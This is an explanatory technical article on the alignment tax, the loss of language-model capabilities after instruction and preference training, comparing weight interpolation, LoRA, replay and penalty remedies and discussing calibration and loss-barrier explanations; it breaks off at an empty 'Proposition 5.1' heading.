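# Weight averaging and low-rank updates as remedies for forgetting in alignment fine-tuning

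## Capability loss after alignment training, and two ways to limit it

Weight averaging and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) are two techniques for limiting the damage that further training can do to a language model's existing abilities. Developers first train a model on general text, then train it on far less data to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second round can make the model a better assistant but worse at other tasks, such as translation. Researchers call such a loss forgetting, or the alignment tax when this kind of training causes it. Weight averaging moves the weights part of the way back to their earlier values after training, while LoRA restricts the form of the weight changes during training.

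### From pretraining to preference training

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge and can translate or summarize if a prompt sets the task up well, but it has been trained to continue text rather than to do what a user asks.

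Instruction tuning narrows that gap by training the model on prompts and good answers written by people, which raises the probability that the model assigns to those answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this stage when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. Later researchers have treated their procedure as standard.

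Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from comparisons instead of model answers. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score answers, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would choose. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the language model to maximize

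average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model).

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model that this stage started from. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the model that maximizes the expression above gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), up to a normalizing constant. Solving for the reward gives β × log(model probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt compete, which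 leaves a loss for each pair of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ).

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities under the trained and reference models, and σ is the logistic function. Training on this loss resembles ordinary supervised learning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that a poor reward model in RLHF can spoil everything learned from it, a weakness that training on this loss avoids.

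### The alignment tax

The phrase "alignment tax" predates InstructGPT. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) applied it to prompting in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They put a long set of sample conversations in a model's prompt to make it behave like a helpful assistant, then checked whether it had become worse at other work, such as writing Python. Large models lost little or no capability, while small models usually lost some. Because no weights changed, removing the prompt reversed the loss.

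Ouyang and colleagues found that alignment training changed GPT-3's weights in ways that made it worse at some tasks. The clearest case is SQuADv2, a reading test in which the model answers questions about a passage or reports that the passage holds no answer. With worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, fell from 69.75 to 51.95 after PPO. Its French-to-English translation score also fell, from 39.93 to 26.58 BLEU, but its accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 61.4% to 71.1%.

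To repair the lost capabilities, Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates on pretraining text into the PPO updates. The SQuADv2 score came back to 69.93 and the translation score to 36.76, and labelers preferred the model's answers about as often as before. This method requires the original pretraining data or something close to it, and many people who fine-tune a released model have neither.

A heavier KL penalty, which holds the model closer to its reference, did not work as a substitute. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient β to 100 times its default value on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the pretrained model as the reference. This did not undo the losses on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the training prompts, so the model's behavior on other kinds of text can shift without increasing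 the penalty.

These results date from 2022, and GPT-3 is now an old model, but the term "alignment tax" is still in use. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applies it to harm to multi-turn dialogue, though with only one worked example. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured the tax on a smaller open model and made weight averaging a leading candidate for reducing it. The size of the tax may also depend on how long developers pretrained the model. Overtrained models, which have seen far more text per parameter than usual, are a particular concern.

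### Interpolation

The simplest form of weight averaging is interpolation between the model before a training stage and the model after it:

new weights = (1 − λ) × starting weights + λ × fine-tuned weights.

The mixing weight λ runs from 0, which returns the starting model, to 1, which returns the fine-tuned one. The formula applies to each parameter separately. If training moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.60, then λ = 0.25 sets it to 0.30. The rule can also be written as starting weights + λ × task vector, where the task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. Interpolation therefore keeps the direction of the change and shortens it. At λ = 0.5, the new model is halfway between the starting and fine-tuned models.

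The method became well known through work on image classifiers. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) mainly studied CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on the ImageNet photo collection improved its accuracy on ImageNet but made it worse at recognizing the same objects in sketches or unusual settings. Interpolation recovered much of the lost robustness. It beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 percentage points across five test sets with shifts of this kind, and also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. The paper recommends λ = 0.5 when nothing else is known about the problem.

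It is somewhat surprising that averaging the weights works, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging two networks that share no training history typically gives a model no better than a random one. Here, though, the fine-tuned model was trained from the starting model, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the line between their weights. The average is a single network of the usual size, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the two models.

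Language model researchers have since adopted the same formula. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses it to try to combine the varied answers of a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from early in supervised fine-tuning with the first-try accuracy of a later one. The paper's coefficient δ is the share of the starting model, so it corresponds to 1 − λ here. Papers differ on this convention, so a reported coefficient of 0.3 can mean that the fine-tuned model's share is 30% or 70%.

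### LoRA

LoRA acts on the weight matrices inside the network. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, it freezes W and trains an addition to it:

new matrix = W + (α/r)AB.

A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The number r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the update. One of the two matrices starts with random entries and the other with zeros, so their product is zero at first and training begins from exactly the starting model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *LoRA*, write the product as BA, with the labels swapped.

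At low ranks, LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning can change each one independently. At rank 16, LoRA trains 65,536 entries in each of A and B, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original. At rank 256, the total is 2,097,152, or 12.5%. The total is proportional to the rank and would match the full matrix at rank 2048.

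LoRA trains few parameters, but its update AB can still change all 16.8 million entries of W. The entries cannot change independently, and whatever the input, the update can shift the layer's output only within a fixed space of r dimensions. This restricts the direction of the change but not its size, which depends on the training run. Even a rank-1 update can move W a long way if its entries are large. Interpolation limits how far the weights move without restricting the direction, a description that fits LoRA only loosely because LoRA does not limit the distance.

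Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to reduce the resources needed to fine-tune very large models, not to prevent forgetting. For GPT-3, they cut the memory needed in training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They expected the change a model needs in order to learn a new task to have low rank anyway, so the restriction would do little harm to performance. After training, a developer can add the scaled product to W and store the result as an ordinary matrix, so the model runs no slower. Interest in LoRA as protection for old abilities came later, and Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested that idea directly in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning.

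### Comparing forgetting at equal learning

A report that a method "forgets less" is not very informative by itself, because a model that does not change forgets nothing. Setting λ or the learning rate to 0 is enough to get that result. Biderman and colleagues call it "trivial" that models which change less will forget less. A useful comparison tests whether a method forgets less than the alternatives when all of them have learned the same amount.

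The invented scores below show how the two comparisons can give different results. Higher is better in the first two columns, and forgetting is the drop from the starting model's score on other tasks.

| Model | Target task | Other tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning, 1 epoch | 40 | 66 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 50 | 62 | 8 |
| Full fine-tuning, 4 epochs | 55 | 56 | 14 |
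| Remedy A | 40 | 66 | 4 |
| Remedy B | 50 | 67 | 3 |
| Remedy C | 38 | 63 | 7 |

All three remedies cause much less forgetting than four epochs (passes through the training data) of full fine-tuning, but only remedy B improves on stopping full fine-tuning early. It matches two epochs of full fine-tuning on the target task and loses 3 points to forgetting instead of 8. Remedy A gives the same result as one epoch of full fine-tuning, which takes less effort. Remedy C is worse than stopping early on both target-task performance and forgetting.

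A setting is on the learning-forgetting frontier if every setting that beats it on one measure does worse on the other. In this table, the frontier consists of the starting model, remedy B and the four-epoch run. The four-epoch run forgets heavily, but it is on the frontier because no other setting reaches 55 on the target task. Whoever will use the model can decide whether the last 5 points on that task are worth losing 11 points elsewhere. Papers often call the frontier a Pareto front. In work on RLHF, the horizontal axis is usually the reward or a preference score, so any flaws in the reward model or judge that produced the score also affect the frontier.

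Tracing a frontier takes many runs, because a fair experiment varies the training length for full fine-tuning, the rank for LoRA and λ for interpolation, then compares curves instead of single points. Wortsman and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for image classifiers and found that interpolation did better than both regularization (penalties that discourage large changes) and checkpoints from partway through fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence than a reduction in forgetting alone, but it concerns a different type of network and a different kind of capability loss.

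### When each remedy applies, and what it restores

Developers can interpolate after training has finished, and trying each new value of λ requires only an evaluation, not another training run. Averaging can also take place during training. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), treats older techniques such as the exponential moving average, which keeps a running mean of the weights, as merging between successive checkpoints. With LoRA, the developer must choose the rank before training and train again to try another. Interpolation and LoRA can be combined, because multiplying LoRA's update by λ after training is the same as interpolating between the starting model and the LoRA-trained one.

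Weight averaging and low-rank updates both keep a model near its starting point, but that starting point differs between studies. Ouyang and colleagues measured losses against GPT-3, a base model. Lin and colleagues began RLHF from an instruction-tuned model and measured losses against that. Interpolating between the instruction-tuned model and the RLHF model can restore capabilities lost during RLHF, but it can't directly restore any that were lost during instruction tuning.

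The choice of baseline can greatly change how large the loss appears. On DROP, without worked examples in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues report scores of 27.53 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, 15.79 after supervised tuning and 13.08 after PPO. The loss after PPO is therefore 14.45 points relative to the base model but only 2.71 relative to the supervised model. The split between the two stages is approximate because the PPO run began from a supervised model with a slightly different training recipe. With worked examples in the prompt, the supervised model scored 35.85, marginally above GPT-3's 35.27, so it had not lost the underlying skill. Some of what these benchmarks record as forgetting is a change in how readily a model shows an ability when the prompt contains no worked examples.

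Fine-tuning a model that is already an assistant may weaken its alignment. Crisostomi cites language models that lost some of their instruction following after fine-tuning on animal sounds or robotics tasks, and whose developers recovered it by merging the earlier model back in. Merging a base model back in after RLHF instead weakens the effects of preference training, since λ = 0 returns the base model, which has had none.

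## Interpolating between the weights before and after alignment

Interpolation produced a strong result in image classification before researchers applied it to language models. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned their main CLIP model, its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet but fell from 73.4% to 68.6% on average across five test sets of unfamiliar images. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning equally (λ = 0.5) gave 86.8% and 76.9%, higher than either model on both measures.

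An interpolated model can be useful without beating both of the models it combines, but it should at least beat choosing between them at random. If each input goes to the fine-tuned model with probability λ and to the other model otherwise, the expected accuracy lies on a straight line between the two models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the interpolated model scored above this line at every λ, on ImageNet and on all five other test sets. Of the alternatives they tried, only an exponential moving average of the weights during training reached the same frontier.

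Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Speciality vs Generality*, tried interpolation on a language model as well as on CLIP. They fine-tuned Galactica-1.3B, a model pretrained on scientific text, on medical exam questions, then tested it on other medical questions, common-sense questions and instruction following. Forgetting was worse on tasks that differed more from the training data. Interpolation gave the best balance overall. LoRA did even better when it could learn the target task well, but did worse than the other methods when the task was hard for it. A later version, retitled *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, covers the same question for preference training.

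### Interpolation against other remedies in RLHF

The later experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA with 3 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues created their starting model by instruction-tuning it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They then trained this model to give helpful and harmless answers, mostly by rejection sampling. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was then trained on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. A full run took ten rounds. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on common-sense question answering, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

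They tested interpolation against a wide range of alternatives:

| Remedy | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps a checkpoint from partway through training | 2, 4, 6 and 8 rounds out of 10 |
| L1 penalty | Penalizes the absolute size of weight changes, which favors changing few weights | Five strengths, from 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Penalizes the squared size of weight changes | Five strengths, from 0.01 to 0.1 |
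| Distillation | Penalizes differences between the outputs of the new and starting models | Strengths of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| LoRA | Restricts the update to low rank | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into the training data | 0.25 to 4 times as much replayed text as alignment data |
| KL penalty | Subtracts a penalty from the reward when output probabilities drift | Coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with PPO |

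Interpolation gave the best frontier overall and also beat stochastic weight averaging, which averages checkpoints saved during training. Lin and colleagues plotted these comparisons without a table of scores, so it is hard to say exactly how large the lead was.

The design makes the remedies easy to compare but departs from ordinary RLHF. To add a remedy such as an L2 penalty to rejection sampling, Lin and colleagues collected the winning answers from a completed run and fine-tuned the starting model on them with the remedy in place, rather than rerunning all ten rounds. The models therefore learned from the same answers, but the experiment did not show how a penalty would affect the answers that a model generates and learns from during training. The comparison also favors interpolation somewhat, because λ takes much less compute to tune than a penalty strength.

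Replay did worse than interpolation on two of the three benchmarks, common-sense questions and translation, and better on reading comprehension. This is surprising, because replay is the only one of these remedies that uses the original pretraining data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed sample was too small to cover everything the model had learned. They put it at about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, which matches the 400 million tokens of alignment data. Their largest setting, four times that amount, would be about 0.13%. Text that requires a particular skill could easily be rare in a sample of either size. Ouyang and colleagues had more success when they mixed pretraining updates into PPO for GPT-3, but they too recovered reading comprehension more fully than translation.

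LoRA's results depended heavily on which blocks Lin and colleagues applied it to. When they updated only the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, they tried ranks from 16 to 512 and got a reasonable reward only at 512. When they also updated the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, rank 16 was enough. A low rank can therefore look too restrictive when the real problem is that LoRA is applied to too few layers.

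The KL penalty only partly reduced forgetting, and interpolation preserved both reward and older abilities much better. This agrees with what Ouyang and colleagues found when they raised the penalty on a small InstructGPT model. However, the test covered a narrow range of penalties. PPO was unstable, and with coefficients below 0.05 the model collapsed before reaching its best reward, so even the weakest penalty on the curve was moderate. Lin and colleagues also ran PPO with three random seeds and kept the best models.

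### The recommended mixing weight of 0.2

Lin and colleagues advise setting their coefficient α to 0.2, which they say consistently reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. Their formula multiplies the RLHF weights by α and the starting weights by 1 − α, so α is the same as λ here. The appendix on implementation confirms this, since the average moves from the instruction-tuned model to the RLHF model as α goes from 0 to 1. Taken literally, the advice is to give the RLHF model a 20% share, which discards four-fifths of the change that RLHF made.

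Such a model seems unlikely to keep the full benefit of preference training. The claim would be much less surprising if 0.2 were the starting model's share, which would make λ 0.8. A change of notation might explain the discrepancy, since *Speciality vs Generality* defined α the other way round, as the pretrained model's share. Several later experiments also cover only α from 0.1 to 0.6, which is an odd range if it leaves out the models closest to full RLHF. However, Lin and colleagues at one point describe α as setting the level of forgetting, which fits the literal reading. The formulas and the appendix support λ = 0.2, but the claim about alignment fits λ = 0.8 better, and the text does not resolve the conflict.

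Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), by contrast, report in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* that interpolating between the supervised and RLHF models reduces the alignment tax but also lowers the reward. They therefore built merging into each step of training. A developer who wants to follow Lin and colleagues' advice can evaluate both 0.2 and 0.8 and check the reward at each.

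The clearest numbers for α = 0.2 come from two larger models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. Lin and colleagues interpolated using mixing weights that varied across layers and averaged 0.2. GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answer beats a reference answer.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
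|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34% | 36.55 |
| After merging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55% | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3% | 38.09 |
| After merging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4% | 38.71 |

Every score improved, including the win rate, so these merges appear to reduce forgetting without loss of alignment. But the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the larger rise in win rate amounts to about ten answers. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement plain interpolation would have achieved.

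### Calibration as part of the alignment tax

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still become less trustworthy if it grows more confident without being right more often. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) argue that this loss of calibration should count as part of the alignment tax. They compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, which had been through all of the developers' alignment training, so their comparison covers more than the RLHF stage that Lin and colleagues studied.

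They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, which on a multiple-choice test is the probability that the model gives to the option it picks. In each bin, the researcher takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

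ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 60 right. Its ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. ECE does not measure accuracy, so a model that is right only 30% of the time can still be well calibrated if its confidence is about 30%.

The table shows what happened on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question across 14 subjects:

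| Model | Base accuracy | Instruction-tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Instruction-tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
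| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Accuracy rose in some models and fell in others, but calibration became much worse in all eight. Llama's ECE roughly tripled, and Gemma-3-4B's increased more than twentyfold. The cause was a jump in confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu and colleagues found that the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after alignment, while Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6%.

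### Merging base and instruction-tuned models

Hu and colleagues tried nine mixing weights, from 0.1 to 0.9, and their λ follows the convention used here. Their main method was spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

new weights = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) × base weights + sin(λΩ) × tuned weights] / sin Ω.

Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights, treated as vectors. When the angle is small, the arc is almost straight, and the formula gives nearly the same result as ordinary interpolation. At λ = 0.5, Gemma-3-12B scored 44.07% on MMLU-Pro with SLERP and 44.04% with ordinary interpolation, above both the base model's 42.35% and the instruction-tuned model's 39.82%.

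Some merges of Llama-3.1-8B also scored higher than both the base and instruction-tuned models. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the base model scored 46.48% and the instruction-tuned model 50.69%. The merge at λ = 0.9 scored 51.02% and had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.198 for the instruction-tuned model. On GPQA, the best merge, at λ = 0.7, scored 32.97%, compared with 31.46% for the base model and 29.11% for the instruction-tuned model. Its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the instruction-tuned model.

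The calibration gains are large, but the accuracy gains over the better parent are only 0.33 points on BBH and 1.51 on GPQA. This version of GPQA has about 1,200 questions, so the gain there is 18 questions, and the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points. Hu and colleagues also varied λ on the same benchmarks whose scores they report. The best of nine noisy scores tends to be higher than the same model would get on new questions, even if no value of λ is truly better. Choosing λ on a separate set of questions would have removed this bias.

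Fixing λ in advance also avoids the problem. Hu and colleagues say that λ = 0.5 works well across benchmarks, which can be checked against their full results for seven models. The next table summarizes the SLERP merges at that setting. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count. The MATH problems are the hardest level of a set of high-school competition questions.

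| Benchmark | Models in which the merge beats both parents | Average change in score from the instruction-tuned model | Average ECE, instruction-tuned → merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 6 of 7 | +2.1 points | 0.44 → 0.17 |
| GPQA | 4 of 7 | +1.3 points | 0.46 → 0.24 |
| BBH | 2 of 7 | −0.3 points | 0.34 → 0.16 |
| IFEval | 0 of 7 | −28.2 points | not reported |
| MATH | 0 of 7 | −13.8 points | not reported |

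Calibration still improves when λ is fixed. The merged model had lower ECE than the instruction-tuned model in all 21 combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy improved less reliably. The merged model beat both parents in 12 of the 21 combinations, and in none of the three with Llama. Half of those 12 were on MMLU-Pro. A default of 0.5 is therefore reasonable for someone who mainly wants better calibration on multiple-choice questions.

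The losses on IFEval and MATH are a much bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the merged model as an assistant. At λ = 0.5, Llama's IFEval score fell from 73.0% to 23.7%. Even the λ = 0.9 merge, which did so well on BBH, scored only 39.2%. Hu and colleagues plot instruction following against calibration and acknowledge the trade-off between them. They claim that merges can be better on both axes when the axes are multiple-choice accuracy and calibration. No merge in their full results matched its instruction-tuned parent on IFEval, whatever the method or λ.

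Some of these losses may come from the way the tests were run. Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH score stayed at about 10% from λ = 0.2 to 0.9, then jumped to 21.8% for the instruction-tuned model. A gradual change in the weights would not normally leave a score flat for so long and then double it. The merged models may have received prompts in a different format from the instruction-tuned model, which would affect written answers more than multiple-choice ones. If so, the losses from merging are smaller than these figures show, but confirming this would require another evaluation with identical prompts.

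A smaller step back from the instruction-tuned model did much less harm to the largest Gemma model. At λ = 0.9, Gemma-3-27B scored 77.6% on IFEval, compared with 80.6% for its instruction-tuned parent, and matched it on MATH at 63.1%. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy rose from 47.8% to 49.8%, and ECE fell from 0.478 to 0.341. Gemma-3-12B got worse on every test as λ rose above 1, past the instruction-tuned model, and its IFEval score was 10.4% at λ = 2.

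Hu and colleagues merged back toward a base model, which undoes instruction tuning along with preference training. This helps explain the heavy losses in instruction following. Merging toward the base model also reduced safety on one measure.

### Diversity and a simpler fix for overconfidence

Alignment training can also make a model's answers more alike, because it concentrates probability on a few responses. Hu and colleagues tested merges of Gemma-3-12B on part of NoveltyBench, which asks open-ended questions, counts the distinct ideas in a model's answers, and gives a utility score that combines novelty and quality. Intermediate merges produced more varied answers than the instruction-tuned model and more useful ones than the base model, whose output was diffuse.

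They found a related benefit on SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give to survey questions and behavioral experiments. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the instruction-tuned one. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will do badly when people disagree, so restoring some uncertainty should help. As before, the merged score is for the best λ and may slightly overstate the benefit.

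A developer who only wants to correct overconfidence can use a simpler method, temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 spreads the probabilities out, lowering confidence without changing which answer ranks first. Hu and colleagues object that this method needs labeled examples from each task to set the constant and cannot improve accuracy or the quality of open-ended answers. These are reasonable arguments for merging, but Hu and colleagues did not report an experiment comparing the two methods. Temperature scaling leaves the weights alone, so it would avoid the loss of instruction following that came with their merges.

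## Why an average of two models can keep the abilities of both

Interpolation can keep most of the gains from fine-tuning while undoing most of the forgetting. Part of the reason lies in the shape of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. As an illustration, suppose that the starting model has the lowest possible loss on the old tasks and the fine-tuned model has the lowest possible loss on the new one. Suppose also that each loss rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point. On the line between the two models:

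old-task loss = a × λ²

new-task loss = b × (1 − λ)².

Full fine-tuning (λ = 1) raises the old-task loss by a and lowers the new-task loss by b. An interpolated model therefore raises the old-task loss by λ²a and lowers the new-task loss by [1 − (1 − λ)²]b.

| Mixing weight λ | Share of the forgetting | Share of the learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 96% |

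Averaging works well because a quadratic curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. The first steps away from the starting model harm the old tasks very little and help the new task a lot, while the last steps do the reverse. At λ = 0.2, the value Lin and colleagues recommend from their formulas, the model would lose almost two-thirds of its gain on the new task, which adds to the doubt about that recommendation.

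The example cannot explain why interpolation beats early stopping. If training moved the weights along the same straight line, the checkpoint halfway along it would be the λ = 0.5 model and would have identical scores.

Real training usually follows a curved path, which can favor either early stopping or interpolation. Suppose training moves two weights, x and y, from 0 to 1, and the new-task loss is 4(1 − x)² + (1 − y)². Gradient descent moves x faster because the loss is more sensitive to it, so x has reached 0.94 by the time y reaches 0.5. A checkpoint saved then has 95% of the learning from the full run. Interpolation gets the same learning at λ = 0.77, with 59% of the full run's forgetting. If the old tasks are also four times as sensitive to x, the checkpoint has 75% of the forgetting, so interpolation is better. If they are equally sensitive to both weights, the checkpoint has 56%,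 so early stopping is slightly better.

If each task's quadratic loss is lowest at one of the two models, their average cannot beat both on the same task, yet Wortsman and colleagues' averaged image classifier did. Lin and colleagues also found that common-sense scores rose early in RLHF before they fell, so the starting model was not at its best on those tasks.

### Loss barriers and a shared starting point

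The quadratic example assumes that the loss has no hill between the two models. In a neural network it often does, and researchers call the height of the hill a loss barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined it for two sets of weights W₁ and W₂ as the worst result on the line between them minus the average of the results at the ends:

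barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)W₁ + λW₂) − ½[L(W₁) + L(W₂)].

L can be the loss or the error rate, which Frankle and colleagues used in their experiments. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. To allow for noise, they accepted a barrier of up to 2 percentage points of error.

This definition suits two models that do a task about equally well. It can mislead when one is much better, as is common with models from before and after fine-tuning. If the loss rises steadily from 1 at one end to 3 at the other, the formula gives a barrier of 1 even though the loss never peaks between them. For such pairs, a more useful check is whether any model on the line does worse than both ends.

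Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of each of several randomly initialized image classifiers, varying only the order of the training images and the random alterations applied to them. Both copies became accurate, but for every network except the smallest, models with weights between those of the two copies had error as high as random guessing. This rise in error disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training for a small network, ResNet-20, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

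Pretraining gives two models a much longer period of shared training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned pairs of image networks from the same pretrained weights and generally found no barrier between them. Some models on the line between two fine-tuned networks did slightly better than either network. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both networks started from the same random weights.

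The distance between the models does not fully explain this difference. On clip art, the pair trained from random weights ended up more than four times as far apart as the fine-tuned pair (822 against 178). On chest X-rays, the two distances were much more similar (255 against 200), yet only the pair trained from random weights had a barrier.

A likely reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. One network might detect fur with its first neuron and grass with its second, while another does the reverse. Both can work equally well, but averaging them position by position produces two neurons that each respond to a mixture of fur and grass. *BUMP* (2026) describes earlier work by Ainsworth and colleagues, who removed the barrier between two networks by reordering the neurons of one to match the other. Fine-tuning avoids the problem because both models begin with every neuron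 in the same place.

Recent tests support this explanation for language models. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) tests interpolation between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On encyclopedia text, the loss fell steadily from the post-trained model to the base model, with no barrier. This evidence is limited because predicting encyclopedia text differs from following instructions. A shared origin also does not always prevent a barrier. In the same tests, the loss rose severely between Qwen2.5-1.5B and versions of it further pretrained on code or math.

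The barrier also depends on the length of fine-tuning. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier between pairs of LoRA-trained models grew with further training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimal training length.

Interpolation is safe to try because there is no barrier between the two models, but this does not explain why their average would be better than both. It also does not explain why averaging does better than early stopping, since checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run are likely to lie in the same low-loss region. Hu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning leaves a model in a narrow region of low loss, where it is overconfident, and that merging moves it back toward the broader region around the base model. They offer this as an interpretation and acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why merged models can outperform the models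 they were made from.

### Features that fail on different inputs

Another explanation is that the two models rely on partly different clues. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, studied averages of two versions of CLIP, one from before fine-tuning on ImageNet and one from after. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the average correctly classified many that both original models got wrong.

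They explain how this can happen with an example about animals. Suppose that in the training photos dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model learns to use an animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and its fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass:

| Model | Dog score | Cow score | Camel score |
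|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but each mistakes the dog for a different animal. Both models' scores also contain evidence for a dog, so averaging preserves that evidence and halves each mistake. This example averages the models' scores, which is simpler than averaging their weights.

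Lin, Tan and colleagues also used a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction. The highlighted areas differed between the two CLIP models, and the averaged model drew on a wider range of them. On two of the five test sets, the averaged model was right in more cases where both models were wrong than its net gain in correct answers over the better model. It must therefore also have got some cases wrong that the better model got right.

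This kind of correction depends on the two models being similarly confident. If the scores of the model that uses fur were three times as large, the averages would be 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cow and 0.9 for camel, so the average would wrongly favor camel. Lin, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident in this way. When they fine-tuned it with methods that limit confidence before averaging, accuracy improved by about 1.9 percentage points across the five test sets. The same problem could affect language models, since Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models are far more confident than their base models.

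### Proposition 5.1

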